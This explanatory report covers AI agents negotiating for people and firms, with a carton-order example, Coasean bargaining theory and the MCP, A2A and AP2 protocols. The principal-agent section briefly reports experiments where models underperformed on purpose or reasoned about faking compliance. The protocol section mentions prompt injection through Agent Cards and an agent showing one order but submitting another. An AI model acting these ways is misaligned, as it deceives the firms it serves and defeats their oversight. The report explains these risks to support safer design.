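# AI agents that negotiate and coordinate for people and firms, and what is left for human intermediaries

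## What does it mean for AI agents to coordinate for people and firms?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write) to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as searching a catalogue, sending a message, filling in a form or making a payment. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. If two principals each send an agent, the agents can exchange offers, settle a price or a date and record the agreement without either principal reading every message. People have long given this kind of work to brokers, secretaries, lawyers and purchasing managers. Economists call these people agents too, but "representative" is clearer here because it leaves "agent" for the software.

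Lassiter and Bent report in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that the field has no standard definition of an agent, and they quote two AI companies that define it differently. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition is based on a language model's control over its own steps and tools, and doesn't mention whom the agent works for. For negotiation, the words "on your behalf" matter most, because every offer is made by or for someone. It also matters that the system acts. A firm whose staff polish their letters with a chatbot has adopted an AI tool, but Gondauri and Batiashvili observe in *The Agentic Economy* (2026) that a firm can use such tools a good deal without delegating any economic decision to software.

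Delegation is attractive because making a deal takes work. Someone has to find a partner, agree on terms and check that the other side keeps to them. Economists call the costs of this work transaction costs, and Ronald Coase used them in 1937 to explain why firms exist. In the chapter *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues give three motives for hiring a representative. The representative's time may be cheaper than the principal's, the representative may be better at the task, or the principal may want to stay hidden, as Disney did when it bought the land for Walt Disney World. The economists, one of whom worked for Amazon at the time, expect the same motives to draw people to AI agents.

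### An order for cartons

Suppose a food firm needs 100,000 printed cartons for a breakfast cereal. Today, four people handle the order. The firm's buyer looks for suppliers and asks for quotes, and a sales representative at the supplier responds. The firm's lawyer reads the terms, including who pays if the allergen list is misprinted, and its finance manager decides whether to approve the payment.

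The buyer already has a quote of 30 cents a carton from another printer, so the firm will pay this supplier at most 30 cents. That is the firm's reservation price, the worst price a party would still accept. The supplier's reservation price is 24 cents, because below that it does better to leave the press idle. The 6-cent gap, worth $6,000 on the whole order, is the surplus, and the price determines how the two sides split it. At 25 cents a carton, the firm gets $5,000 and the supplier $1,000; at 29 cents, the firm gets $1,000 and the supplier $5,000.

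Before the buyer and the sales representative discuss price, they have to find an hour for a call. This is a coordination problem. Both could do Tuesday at ten or Thursday at three, and neither cares which, as long as they pick the same one. Neither gains by misleading the other.

The price is a bargaining problem. Both sides gain from any price between 24 and 30 cents, but each cent gained by one side is lost by the other, so each has a reason to hide its reservation price. If the buyer claims he can pay no more than 25 cents and the sales representative claims she can accept no less than 28, they may fail to make a deal and lose a combined gain of $6,000. *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) describes bargaining as a search through a space of possible agreements. Each party will accept some region of that space, and a deal is possible where the regions overlap,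 but neither party can see the other's region.

The supplier's standard board goes soft in the damp warehouse where the cereal will sit. The buyer knows only about the warehouse, and the sales representative knows only about the board. Both would choose a coated board if they put the two facts together, so they have a communication problem and no conflict of interest. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) built an early scheme for negotiation between computers around a similar problem, in which no machine had enough information to do the whole job. A machine with a task announced it to the others, those that could do it sent bids, and the first machine awarded the contract. A protocol is a shared format and set of rules for exchanging messages. Smith's announcements had fixed slots for the kind of task, who might bid, what a bid had to contain and the deadline. He simulated a network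 that tracked vehicles without needing any one machine to direct the whole. The sensor machines bid to the nearest processing machine, and the processing machines chose among the bidders so as to spread their sensors over the area.

Most real orders mix the three problems. Suppose delivery three weeks later would save the supplier 2 cents a carton, because it could print the cartons with another job, and would cost the firm only half a cent. The later date would raise the surplus from 6 cents to 7.5. But the two sides are unlikely to find this better deal unless they disclose something about their own costs, and what they disclose can be used against them when they negotiate the price. A supplier that learns the firm would pay up to 30 cents will ask for 30. Jennings and colleagues pointed out that a reply such as "the price is fine, but the date is too late" guides the search for a deal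 much better than a bare refusal, and that the more a reply contains, the easier it is to work out the other party's limits.

### Bargaining software before language models

Smith's machines had no owners with rival interests. Programs that bargained for such owners followed in the 1990s. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites as one landmark a set of formulas from 1998 that computed the next offer from the deadline and the other side's behaviour. Automated auctions left programs less to decide, and Jennings and colleagues observed that in some kinds of auction the best a program can do is bid up to its true reservation price. Yet sixteen years after their paper, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues found in *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* that truly autonomous negotiators had rarely reached real use. One obstacle they named was that users cannot or will not spell out what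 they want. The older programs generally needed a utility function, a formula that scores every possible deal, and they exchanged offers in fixed fields. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a 2022 program that joined a language model to a planning module and reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes today's agents as able to take a goal that the principal states in a sentence of ordinary instructions. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses that an agent can also back its offer with reasons and not rely on the price alone. It is less clear how much the talk changes the outcome. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained with each other over supply contracts, sending free text along with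 formal offers that a computer can check. The main patterns persisted when the researchers allowed only the formal offers.

### The principal-agent problem

Delegating the order saves the food firm effort but creates a problem. The buyer knows things the firm does not, such as how hard he pressed the supplier, and he may want things it does not, such as a quick deal before his holiday. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, with the firm as the principal and the buyer as the agent. In its classic form, it causes harm only when the buyer has both private knowledge and different aims. If he wanted exactly what the firm wants, his extra knowledge would do no harm, and if the firm watched him all day, he could do little to pursue his own aims.

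Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the resulting costs into three parts in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their division to AI. The firm spends money on watching the buyer, for example by having the finance manager compare quotes. The buyer makes an effort to show good faith, for example by declaring every gift. The third part is the residual loss, which remains despite these measures. If the buyer settles at 28 cents when he could have had 26, the firm is $2,000 worse off.

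An AI agent can fail its principal even though it has no holiday to catch. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), says that most agents at the time of writing arguably have no hidden agenda, but it cites controlled experiments in which advanced models underperformed on purpose or reasoned about faking compliance. It also warns about objectives that leave something out. An agent told to get the lowest price for cartons might get it by choosing board that collapses in the warehouse. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two causes of such failures. Either the principal cannot state everything that matters, or the agent misreads what the principal did state. They expect more trouble where people care about many things at once, so buying a house is harder for an agent than selling one, where price and speed are nearly all that counts. By the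 same reasoning, reordering the same cartons should be easier for an agent than placing the first order for a new product.

The usual remedy is incentive pay, such as a bonus for a buyer who saves the firm money, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that this does not work on a program. An AI agent can still serve someone else's interests. Shahidi and colleagues warn that a marketplace that provides the agent may steer its users towards what it wants to sell.

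An AI agent, unlike a buyer on the telephone, can record everything it reads and sends, but the firm using it may still know less than the agent does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) answers a version of the objection that such records would close this gap. It argues that a view of a model's internal states would not allow reliable conclusions about its intent, and that monitoring is costly anyway. For a firm, the cost is probably the stronger reason. It could learn more from complete logs than it ever learned from a human buyer, but only if someone reads them, and a finance manager with a hundred orders to review will not read the thousands of messages behind them. So when the firm lets an agent do more, its staff have less to review and more can go wrong without their noticing.

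### Five tasks, and who does them

A human intermediary is a person who stands between parties and passes on information, brokers, approves or vouches. The four people in the carton order do five kinds of work, and most of them do more than one.

The buyer acts as a router of information, sending the quote to finance, the clause on misprints to the lawyer, and the news about the damp to the supplier. The sales representative translates when she turns "it has to survive our warehouse" into a grade of board, and so does the lawyer when he turns a worry about allergens into a clause. The buyer and the sales representative bargain. The finance manager is an approver, meaning that the order does not take effect without her consent. Several of them also vouch for something or answer for it. The sales representative promises that the plant can deliver by March, and the buyer has to face the production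 manager if it does not.

How much of this passes to an agent depends on how the firm sets it up as well as on what the agent can do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision. A capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. They grade agents by the user's role, in order of increasing autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything, while an observer can only read the logs and use an emergency switch. Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remote-controlled undersea work.

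For the cartons three settings are enough. The agent may advise while the buyer acts; it may act but wait for the finance manager's consent before it commits the firm; or it may act alone. On the food firm's side the work then falls out like this:

| Task | Agent advises | Agent acts with approval | Agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing information | Buyer, with suggestions | Agent | Agent |
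| Translating | Agent drafts, people check | Agent | Agent |
| Bargaining | Buyer, with suggested offers | Agent, up to a provisional deal | Agent |
| Approving | Finance manager | Finance manager, order by order | Finance manager, in advance and by limits |
| Vouching and answering | People | People | People, who saw less of the deal |

When the agent needs her approval, the finance manager still makes the decision, but the agent controls what reaches her. She sees the order it proposes, described in its words, and not the quotes it discarded. The agent may also have to judge which actions need her consent, and Feng and colleagues list as an open question how it can reliably tell which actions are consequential.

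When the agent acts alone, the person it acts for consents beforehand to limits, such as paying at most 28 cents a carton, buying at most 100,000 cartons, and using only three named printers. A record of these limits is called a mandate. If a case falls outside the mandate, the agent should hand the decision back to a human, which is called escalation.

People who pass on requests also catch mistakes. A buyer who gets a request for a million cartons, when the usual order is a hundred thousand, calls to check. Tomašev and colleagues fear that AI agents will not check, because current models tend to carry out any request that does not trigger a safety rule. When agents pass work along in a chain, each may become an "unthinking router" and let the error through.

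Responsibility for the result is the task that shifts least from people to AI agents. The sales representative who promised the cartons by March could lose her job, her reputation and the customer if they arrive late. An agent can make the same promise but has nothing of its own to lose, so the food firm has to hold the supplier using the agent responsible.

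## Why might agents replace platforms, brokers and managers?

The food firm buys its cartons from a printer, but it could instead buy a press, hire someone to run it and make them itself. Economists in the 1930s usually said that prices coordinate production. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that this does not describe what happens inside a firm, where a worker changes departments because a manager tells him to, whatever has happened to relative prices.

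Coase argued that firms have managers, rather than relying on prices alone to coordinate work, because using the market has transaction costs. Brokers who sell information about prices reduce the cost of searching, he noted, but don't eliminate it. Some needs are also hard to write down in advance. The food firm may know that it will need printing next year without knowing which designs it will want in which weeks. An employment contract handles this at little cost. The press operator agrees, for a wage, to follow the manager's directions within certain limits, and the manager can decide the details later. A mandate for an AI agent has much the same form.

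Managing costs money too, which is why the economy is not one big firm. Coase thought that as a firm took on more transactions, each extra one would cost more to organise and the firm's managers would make more mistakes. So a firm grows until handling one more transaction inside it costs as much as handling it on the market or in another firm.

### Why firms could shrink or grow

Agents could either shrink or enlarge firms, because they make the market cheaper to use but may also make managing cheaper. Coase saw both effects in the telephone. He expected it to enlarge firms by making distant operations easier to direct, but added in a footnote that it would shrink them if it lowered the cost of using the market more than the cost of managing.

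Suppose the printer charges 26 cents a carton and dealing with the printer adds 3 cents. Printing a carton in-house costs 25 cents, and managing the press adds 5.

| | Buying a carton | Making a carton | The food firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 26 + 3 = 29 cents | 25 + 5 = 30 cents | Buys |
| Agents help mostly with dealing | 26 + 1 = 27 cents | 25 + 4 = 29 cents | Buys |
| Agents help mostly with managing | 26 + 2 = 28 cents | 25 + 1 = 26 cents | Makes |

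If agents mainly lower the cost of managing, the food firm stops buying cartons and makes its own, even though buying has also become cheaper. A rival that can print cartons for 23.5 cents already makes its own today, because making them costs 28.5 cents in total and buying them costs 29. If agents mainly lower the cost of dealing with suppliers, the rival starts to buy, because making cartons then costs 27.5 cents and buying them costs 27.

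*The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that firms will get smaller, but unevenly, because they cannot easily split off work that depends on their central records or on strict oversight. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies the argument to companies that sell ready-made AI packages for one field, such as law or accounting. Customers bought the whole package because fitting separate components together cost more than the seller's premium. When an agent can fit the components together, customers will pay less for the parts it can assemble easily, but they will still pay for the hard ones.

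*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives reasons to expect agents to make firms larger. Many of the limits on a firm's size come from people, who communicate slowly and mostly dislike work. Agents can exchange information almost instantly and might be designed not to shirk. A firm can also copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones as the cost of maintaining many different capabilities falls. They add that large firms don't necessarily have market power, and that market power doesn't necessarily harm consumers.

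Both cases depend on agents lowering the cost of organising work, but agents can also introduce errors and extra work. According to *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026), when agents pass work to each other, details can drop out of summaries, meanings can drift between hand-offs, and someone has to check the result. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that a buyer may remain accountable for work that someone else produced. The food firm might buy an allergen check from a stranger for a few cents, but it would have to recall the cereal if the check were wrong. This risk is a reason to keep some work in-house, however cheap it becomes to buy.

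### What agents could take from brokers

Agents challenge brokers more directly than they challenge managers. Shahidi and colleagues think people may accept a slightly worse result from an agent if it saves them enough effort. They expect agents to catch on first where people already pay a representative or where a large platform matches strangers, as in housing, hiring and freelance work. In these markets the stakes are often high, there are many possible partners, and one side has far more experience. A family that buys a house once a decade, for example, may face a seller's representative who does deals every week.

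Agents could also take on work that no broker does now because it would not be worth the fee. Few people would pay someone to find the parts for a leaking sink, compare a dozen plumbers and book one.

Human representatives often charge a percentage of the deal. Shahidi and colleagues attribute the high fees in adversarial deals to the scarcity of the best representatives and the extra effort that performance-based pay encourages. Copying software costs almost nothing, so agents should be cheaper. But if an agent bargains better with more computing power, its price could also rise with the stakes. Some providers may give agents away and earn money from advertising, as search engines do.

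The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, published the chapter with a response by Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft, which sells AI agents. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, he accepts the forecast for the early period, when people fit agents into their existing routines and spend their own time on other tasks. He expects people to rebuild those routines around agents later. The gains may then come from huge numbers of purchases worth less than a cent each, which no human would bother to make. If he's right, looking at which markets have the most brokers today is a poor way to predict where agents will be used in the long run.

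Rothschild also complains that researchers tend to compare agents with an all-knowing ideal rather than with the people they would replace. Buyers are often unsure what they want, and human brokers misread them too. The complaint seems fair for an agent that draws up a shortlist, but Rothschild treats an agent that completes the purchase as a harder case, because a misunderstanding then wastes the buyer's money as well as time.

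Even if each person who adopts an agent chooses sensibly, the market as a whole can get worse. An agent lets a jobseeker send a hundred tailored applications with almost no effort, but when everyone does this, employers receive too many applications and find it harder to pick the right person. Each application also carries less information about the applicant. A commenter on a later essay about agents argued that some transaction costs are useful because a person who takes the trouble to overcome them reveals something about what they want or can do.

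Agents could also cause problems with pricing. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to hurt sellers that profit from customers' mistakes, such as phone companies whose customers choose contracts that don't suit their usage. Those sellers may respond by making their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. Agents may also tell sellers more about each buyer, which would let sellers offer a closer match but also charge that buyer more.

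### Who owns the agent

A two-sided platform is a business that connects two groups, as a booking site connects hotels and guests. Rothschild argues, as he and colleagues had earlier, that these platforms dominate because they hold the data, have the computing power and make it easy for the two sides to communicate. If consumers and businesses controlled their own data and had enough computing power, communication would be the main bottleneck left. Agents that talk to each other in ordinary language could almost remove it.

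Suppose a guest pays $200 for a room through a booking site that keeps $30. Her agent could instead contact the hotel's agent directly, explain that she arrives at midnight and can't manage stairs, and agree on $185. She would save $15, and the hotel would earn $15 more. But the site also found the hotel, checked that it existed and would have found her another room if this one had flooded. Rothschild counts discovery, validation and putting things right among a platform's advantages. If those services are worth $10 to the guest, she is only $5 better off without the site. So agents mainly threaten the part of the fee that pays for communication, and a platform that keeps the rest of the business may have to lower its price.

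All this assumes that her agent can reach the hotel's. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that a user brings to a platform from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent works at once and can use data that outsiders can't see, but it may ignore offers on other sites, and users can't take it with them when they leave. A user's own agent saves the platform some computing costs but deprives it of information about its customers and the chance to steer them, so the platform has a good reason to keep that agent out. Some platforms already try to block outside agents through site rules, terms of service and lawsuits.

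Platforms can object that outside agents use listings and reviews the platforms paid to collect. A platform that gets nothing in return may spend less on them. Rothschild also thinks today's outside agents cannot last, because clicking through web pages built for people is unreliable and puts the agents in conflict with the businesses they visit. He expects consumers' own agents to deal directly with agents that businesses provide. But he warns that platforms could confine agents to their own systems and so keep a disproportionate share of the gains. A hotel's dependence on one site may matter as much as the technology, because a hotel that gets most of its guests there will hesitate to offer outsiders a better price.

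### Paying a neighbour not to have a party

The most hopeful version of the argument extends beyond buying and selling to the harms people do to one another. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) considered a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Most economists had concluded that the owner should pay for the damage or face some other restriction. Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the owner and the neighbours would agree on whatever arrangement was worth most to them together, whichever side the law favoured. Economists call this the Coase theorem, which Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, describes as one of the most influential and controversial ideas in economics since the Second World War.

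Bargaining takes time and effort, and governments often impose a general rule because millions of people can't negotiate with each other. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that agents could make negotiation on that scale possible. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and it assumes agents far more capable than today's. In one of its examples, a family's agent puts a price on diesel fumes because a child has asthma, and a delivery truck's agent either pays it or sends the truck down another street.

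A smaller case shows how bargaining costs can block a worthwhile deal. Suppose a party is worth $150 to its host, and the noise costs each of 40 neighbours $5, or $200 in total. The law allows the party. Cancelling it would produce a net gain of $50, so the neighbours could pay the host to call it off. But if explaining, haggling and collecting the money takes $10 worth of time per neighbour, bargaining costs $400, eight times the gain, and the party goes ahead.

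If agents can do the same work for 10 cents a neighbour, the total cost is $4, and $46 of gain remains. Each neighbour might pay the host $4, giving him $160, which is $10 more than the party was worth to him. Each neighbour would then spend $4.10, including the cost of the agent, to avoid $5 of noise.

### Free riders and holdouts

But a neighbour who pays nothing enjoys the same quiet. At $4 each, the deal still works with two such free riders, because the other 38 neighbours pay $152. With a third, the total falls to $148 and the host prefers to have his party. Every neighbour can hope to be one of the two free riders. Easier communication doesn't help with this, and an agent that looks only for its principal's best deal may make it worse.

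The agents could sign an all-or-nothing contract, under which nobody pays unless all 40 do. This prevents free riding, but it gives each neighbour a veto, so any one of them can refuse to join unless the other 39 cover his share.

Vetoes do more damage if the neighbours have a legal right to quiet and the host must buy it from every one of them. If the party is now worth $300 to him and still does only $200 of harm, he could compensate the neighbours, go ahead and be $100 better off. But if 38 neighbours ask for $5 each and two hold out for $60 each, he would have to pay $310, so he gives up.

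Krier illustrates this problem with the example of a developer who needs the consent of a group of homeowners. The homeowners could form a bargaining club, in which each privately enters the lowest sum they would accept and software turns the figures into a single offer that the developer can take or leave. Every member gets the same payment. Krier argues that exaggerating then can't increase a member's payment and can only prevent the deal.

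That does not follow if the payment has to satisfy every member, because everyone is then paid the highest figure any member enters. Suppose 39 neighbours would accept $5 and one needs $7. Everyone gets $7, and the host pays $280. If the one who needs $7 enters $7.40, everyone gets $7.40 and the host pays $296, which is still less than the party is worth to him. The club could pay the average of the figures, but then the neighbour who needs $7 gets $5.05 for a party he would have refused at that price.

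If people still demand absurd sums, Krier suggests taxing them on the price they claim. Someone who blocks a building by valuing his house at $10 million would have to pay tax on $10 million. Krier would also make people who veto a project compensate those who lose by its failure. Either measure might work, but someone would have to assess what holdouts owe and force them to pay it. Krier wants the state to keep protecting people from violence, defining basic rights and enforcing contracts, but solving the holdout problem seems to require it to do more.

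### Hidden reservation prices

Exaggeration can spoil a deal between two people as well. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one buyer and one seller of a single object, neither of whom knows what it is worth to the other. They showed that in general no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without a subsidy from outside. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, state the result as a conflict between four requirements:

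- Neither side loses by taking part (individual rationality).
- The procedure needs no outside money (budget balance).
- Honesty is each side's best policy (incentive compatibility).
- A deal happens whenever the object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller (efficiency).

The conflict arises when the two sides can't be sure beforehand that a deal is worth making.

The carton example shows why the subsidy is needed. The food firm would pay up to 30 cents a carton, and the printer would accept 24. The firm has no reason to understate its limit if its answer doesn't affect the price it pays, so it should pay the printer's figure, 24 cents. By the same reasoning, the printer should receive the firm's figure, 30 cents. Neither then has a reason to lie, but someone else has to cover the 6-cent difference on each carton.

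Without that money, some good deals fail. Suppose each side submits a sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if the firm's price is at least as high as the printer's. Each reservation price is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 30 cents, and each side knows only its own. In the standard solution, where each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's, the firm bids two-thirds of its reservation price plus 7.5 cents, and the printer asks two-thirds of its own plus about 9.2 cents.

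If the firm would pay up to 30 cents a carton and the printer would accept as little as 24, the firm bids 27.5, the printer asks about 25.2, and they trade. If their limits are 28 and 26, the firm bids about 26.2 and the printer asks 26.5, so they don't trade, and they lose 2 cents a carton that they could have shared. Under this rule they trade only if the surplus is at least 2.5 cents. No other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better on average here. The rule misses seven of every sixteen worthwhile deals, but these are the small ones and account for only about 16% of the total gain.

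Even cleverer agents would have to change the conditions to get around this, because the proof covers every procedure, including one in which a neutral computer hears both sides in secret. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. An early draft of the paper also cites work showing that the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Agents can probably help most by bringing in more buyers and sellers, because an agent can ask fifty printers for a quote as easily as three. Fixing the price in advance also removes the conflict, if one counts only the deals that both sides would accept at that price. But Segal-Halevi and Hassidim prove that the conflict returns when there are several units or several kinds of goods, and most business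 orders involve one or the other.

Agents could also make deals harder to reach. Hadfield and Koh cite an old finding that people and firms often gain by sending a representative who is less eager for a deal than they are. They can only choose among the human representatives they can find, but they may be able to give an AI agent almost any preferences. If the food firm and the printer both send agents that are too ready to walk away, they may lose a deal that the buyer and the sales representative would have made.

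### Who holds the right, and who can pay

When the law allowed the party, which was worth $150 to the host, the neighbours paid him $160 to cancel it. If they had a right to quiet instead, he would have to offer them at least $200, more than the party is worth to him, so he wouldn't hold it. The party doesn't happen in either case, which is consistent with Coase's argument, but the host ends up with $160 in the first and nothing in the second. Krier accepts that easy bargaining can't settle who should start with the right, and leaves that choice to existing law and democratic politics.

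Even if bargaining were free, who holds the right at the start could also decide whether the party happens. Suppose the neighbours are poor and can spare only $3 each to stop it, but would each want at least $5 to allow it. If the host holds the right, they can raise only $120 and the party goes ahead. If they hold it, they want $200 and there is no party. Krier concedes the point with the example of a poor farmer who accepts a low price for the right to pollute because he needs cash. People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, and Krier leaves open whether agents should correct for this or respect it.

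Who owns the assets can determine whether an efficient deal is possible. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, studied two parties trading two different assets with private information, voluntary participation and no subsidy. If one party owns both assets, efficient trade is possible when either asset can substitute for the other, but impossible when they are worth more together. If each party owns one, the reverse is true.

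Krier proposes that governments or charities pay for a basic agent for everyone so that poor people don't bargain at a disadvantage, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. He expects the cost to be small and observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But rich people may still get better agents if more computing power improves performance, as Shahidi and colleagues suggest. Even an excellent free agent would not increase the amount a poor person can afford to offer.

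Krier's other answer is to decide some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by a vote in which everyone counts equally. Yet in his example of a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood, the highest bidder wins.

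## How does one agent find another and make an agreement with it?

Suppose the food firm lets an agent place the carton order on its own, within limits. The agent has to find a printer, make sure it has reached the right one, ask for a quote, agree on a price, pay and keep a record. In late 2026 no single protocol covers all of this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools such as databases. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent ask another to do work. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what an agent may buy and how much it may pay, but none of the three sets the price.

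### Checking the stock

To begin the order, the agent checks the firm's stock records through MCP, a shared format that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. A small program called an MCP server gives the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The language model chooses a tool, such as "look up stock", and the software around the model sends the request and brings back the answer. Without a shared format, developers have to write a connector for each pairing of an application and a tool, so ten applications and fifty tools could need 500 connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 60.

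Some tools change records or spend money, and the buyer may want to confirm before they run. In the July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server can reply that it needs more input and attach its questions. The agent's software then repeats the request with the answers included. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require any particular way of asking. A firm could let its agent run most tools without showing anyone a prompt.

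Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, point out that access to a tool is easier to standardise than trust in it. The tool's description explains how to use it but doesn't establish that a particular agent is allowed to use it for a particular purpose, so the food firm has to add its own controls.

### Finding the printer

The stock system only carries out requests, but the printer has its own interests and will send its own agent. A2A is for exchanges of this kind. Google released it in April 2025, and its developers finalized version 1.0 in March 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that it moved in August to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that also oversees MCP.

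The printer publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on its website. The card gives the agent's name, its skills, the address for requests and how to log in (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). One skill might be "folding cartons", with the tags "food" and "short runs".

The fixed address helps only an agent that already knows the printer's website. A2A has no standard directory, so the food firm must rely on someone else's catalogue or keep its own list. A2A also has no shared vocabulary for skills, so a language model may have to guess whether "short runs" includes 100,000 cereal boxes.

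A fraudster could copy the printer's card and change only the address for requests. A card's text could also contain a prompt injection, which makes an agent follow instructions its principal did not give. To protect its card from tampering, the printer can add a digital signature, a code computed from the file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. But specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the signature as optional, so a card can be valid without one.

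A valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since the key's holder signed it. Ghumare stresses that the food firm must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key, since a swindler can also sign his own card. The buyer can help most here by naming three printers that the firm already knows and taking their web addresses from old invoices.

### Asking for a quote

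The food firm's agent messages the printer's agent to request 100,000 printed cereal cartons by 1 March. An A2A message can combine text, files, links and structured data such as a table of dimensions. The printer's agent may reply at once or open a task, which is a piece of work with its own number and a state that both sides can follow. The task moves from "submitted" to "working" and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

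A task can also pause. The state "input required" means the printer's agent needs more information. It might ask where the firm will store the cartons, which gives the firm's agent or the buyer a chance to mention the damp. The state "authorisation required" means the printer's agent needs a credential or a person's approval, perhaps to open the firm's private artwork library.

Requests for approval can also pass up a delegation chain. The printer's agent might ask a paper mill's agent to reserve the board, and the mill might want the food firm's consent before cutting it. The printer's agent would then pause its own task and pass the request up. Ghumare describes two safeguards. Passwords and other credentials should travel by a separate channel, because any agent in the chain could read credentials that passed through it. The pause itself also gives no one permission to act.

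While the printer's agent works, the food firm sees the state of the task and its results, but not the model, tools or plan behind them. Engineers call this opaque execution. It suits firms with rival interests, because the printer doesn't want a customer to see its costs. Xiong and colleagues warn that it also makes errors harder to trace and liability harder to assign. If the quote is wrong, the food firm can't tell whether the printer's agent misread the artwork or used last year's price for board.

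Suppose the quote is 29 cents a carton. The food firm's agent offers 25, and after a few more messages the two agents settle on 27. A2A carries these messages, but it has no set form for an offer or an acceptance. Smith's 1980 scheme, with its fixed slots, was stricter. Under A2A the agents must agree on a form themselves or judge from the wording whether "we could probably do 27" commits the printer. They must also keep the task open while they negotiate, or start a new one, because a message to a completed task produces an error.

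It is hard to tell how many firms use A2A for anything like this. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that some already run it in supply chains and financial services. These are the foundation's own figures, and backing a standard takes little effort. The uses it describes most fully are on phones, where an assistant such as Huawei's Celia hands a task to an app, which is very different from two firms' agents negotiating an order.

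### Permission to buy and pay

Google developed AP2 and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for standards that replace passwords. The alliance is using it as a starting point for its own specifications. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the seller. A Payment Mandate covers what the agent may pay, and the agent shows it to the companies that handle the money. Each can start as an open mandate, which contains only limits. The agent adds a closed mandate when it has a particular order to pay for.

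If the finance manager is available at the end, she can approve the final order directly, without the open stage. In this example she wants the agent to finish without her, so she signs the limits beforehand. The agent drafts them, but she reads and signs them on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model. AP2's designers treat the agent as a possible attacker that might otherwise show her one order and submit another. The open mandates also name the agent's key, so no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the job allows.

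Her limits fit AP2's ready-made forms only in part:

| The firm's limit | How AP2 can record it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| One of three named printers | List of allowed merchants | The printer |
| 100,000 cartons of a given type | Item number and exact quantity | The printer |
| At most $28,000, or 28 cents a carton | Range for the total payment | The companies handling the payment |
| Delivery by 1 March | No ready-made form | Nobody, unless developers add a test |

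The firm can't authorise "up to 100,000 cartons" with the standard test, because that test requires an exact quantity. Developers can add new kinds of limit, such as a delivery date, by defining the fields and how to check them. The printer's software would also have to support the new test.

Because the spending limit is in the Payment Mandate, the printer doesn't have to see it while the agents bargain. But AP2 allows a seller to process its own payments, and a printer that does so may learn the limit before negotiating the next order.

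Once the agents have settled on 27 cents, the messages run as follows:

1. The printer signs a checkout, a document that lists 100,000 cartons at a total of $27,000.
2. The food firm's agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from the text. If anyone changes the price or the quantity afterwards, the hash no longer matches.
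3. The agent sends its Payment Mandates, open and closed, to the credential provider, the company that supplies the firm's payment details. Its software checks that $27,000 is within the limit and returns a payment token.
4. The agent sends the token and its Checkout Mandates to the printer. The printer's software checks the hash, the item, the quantity and the printer's own place on the list.
5. The printer's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment.
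6. The printer signs a receipt for the order, and the processor signs one for the payment.

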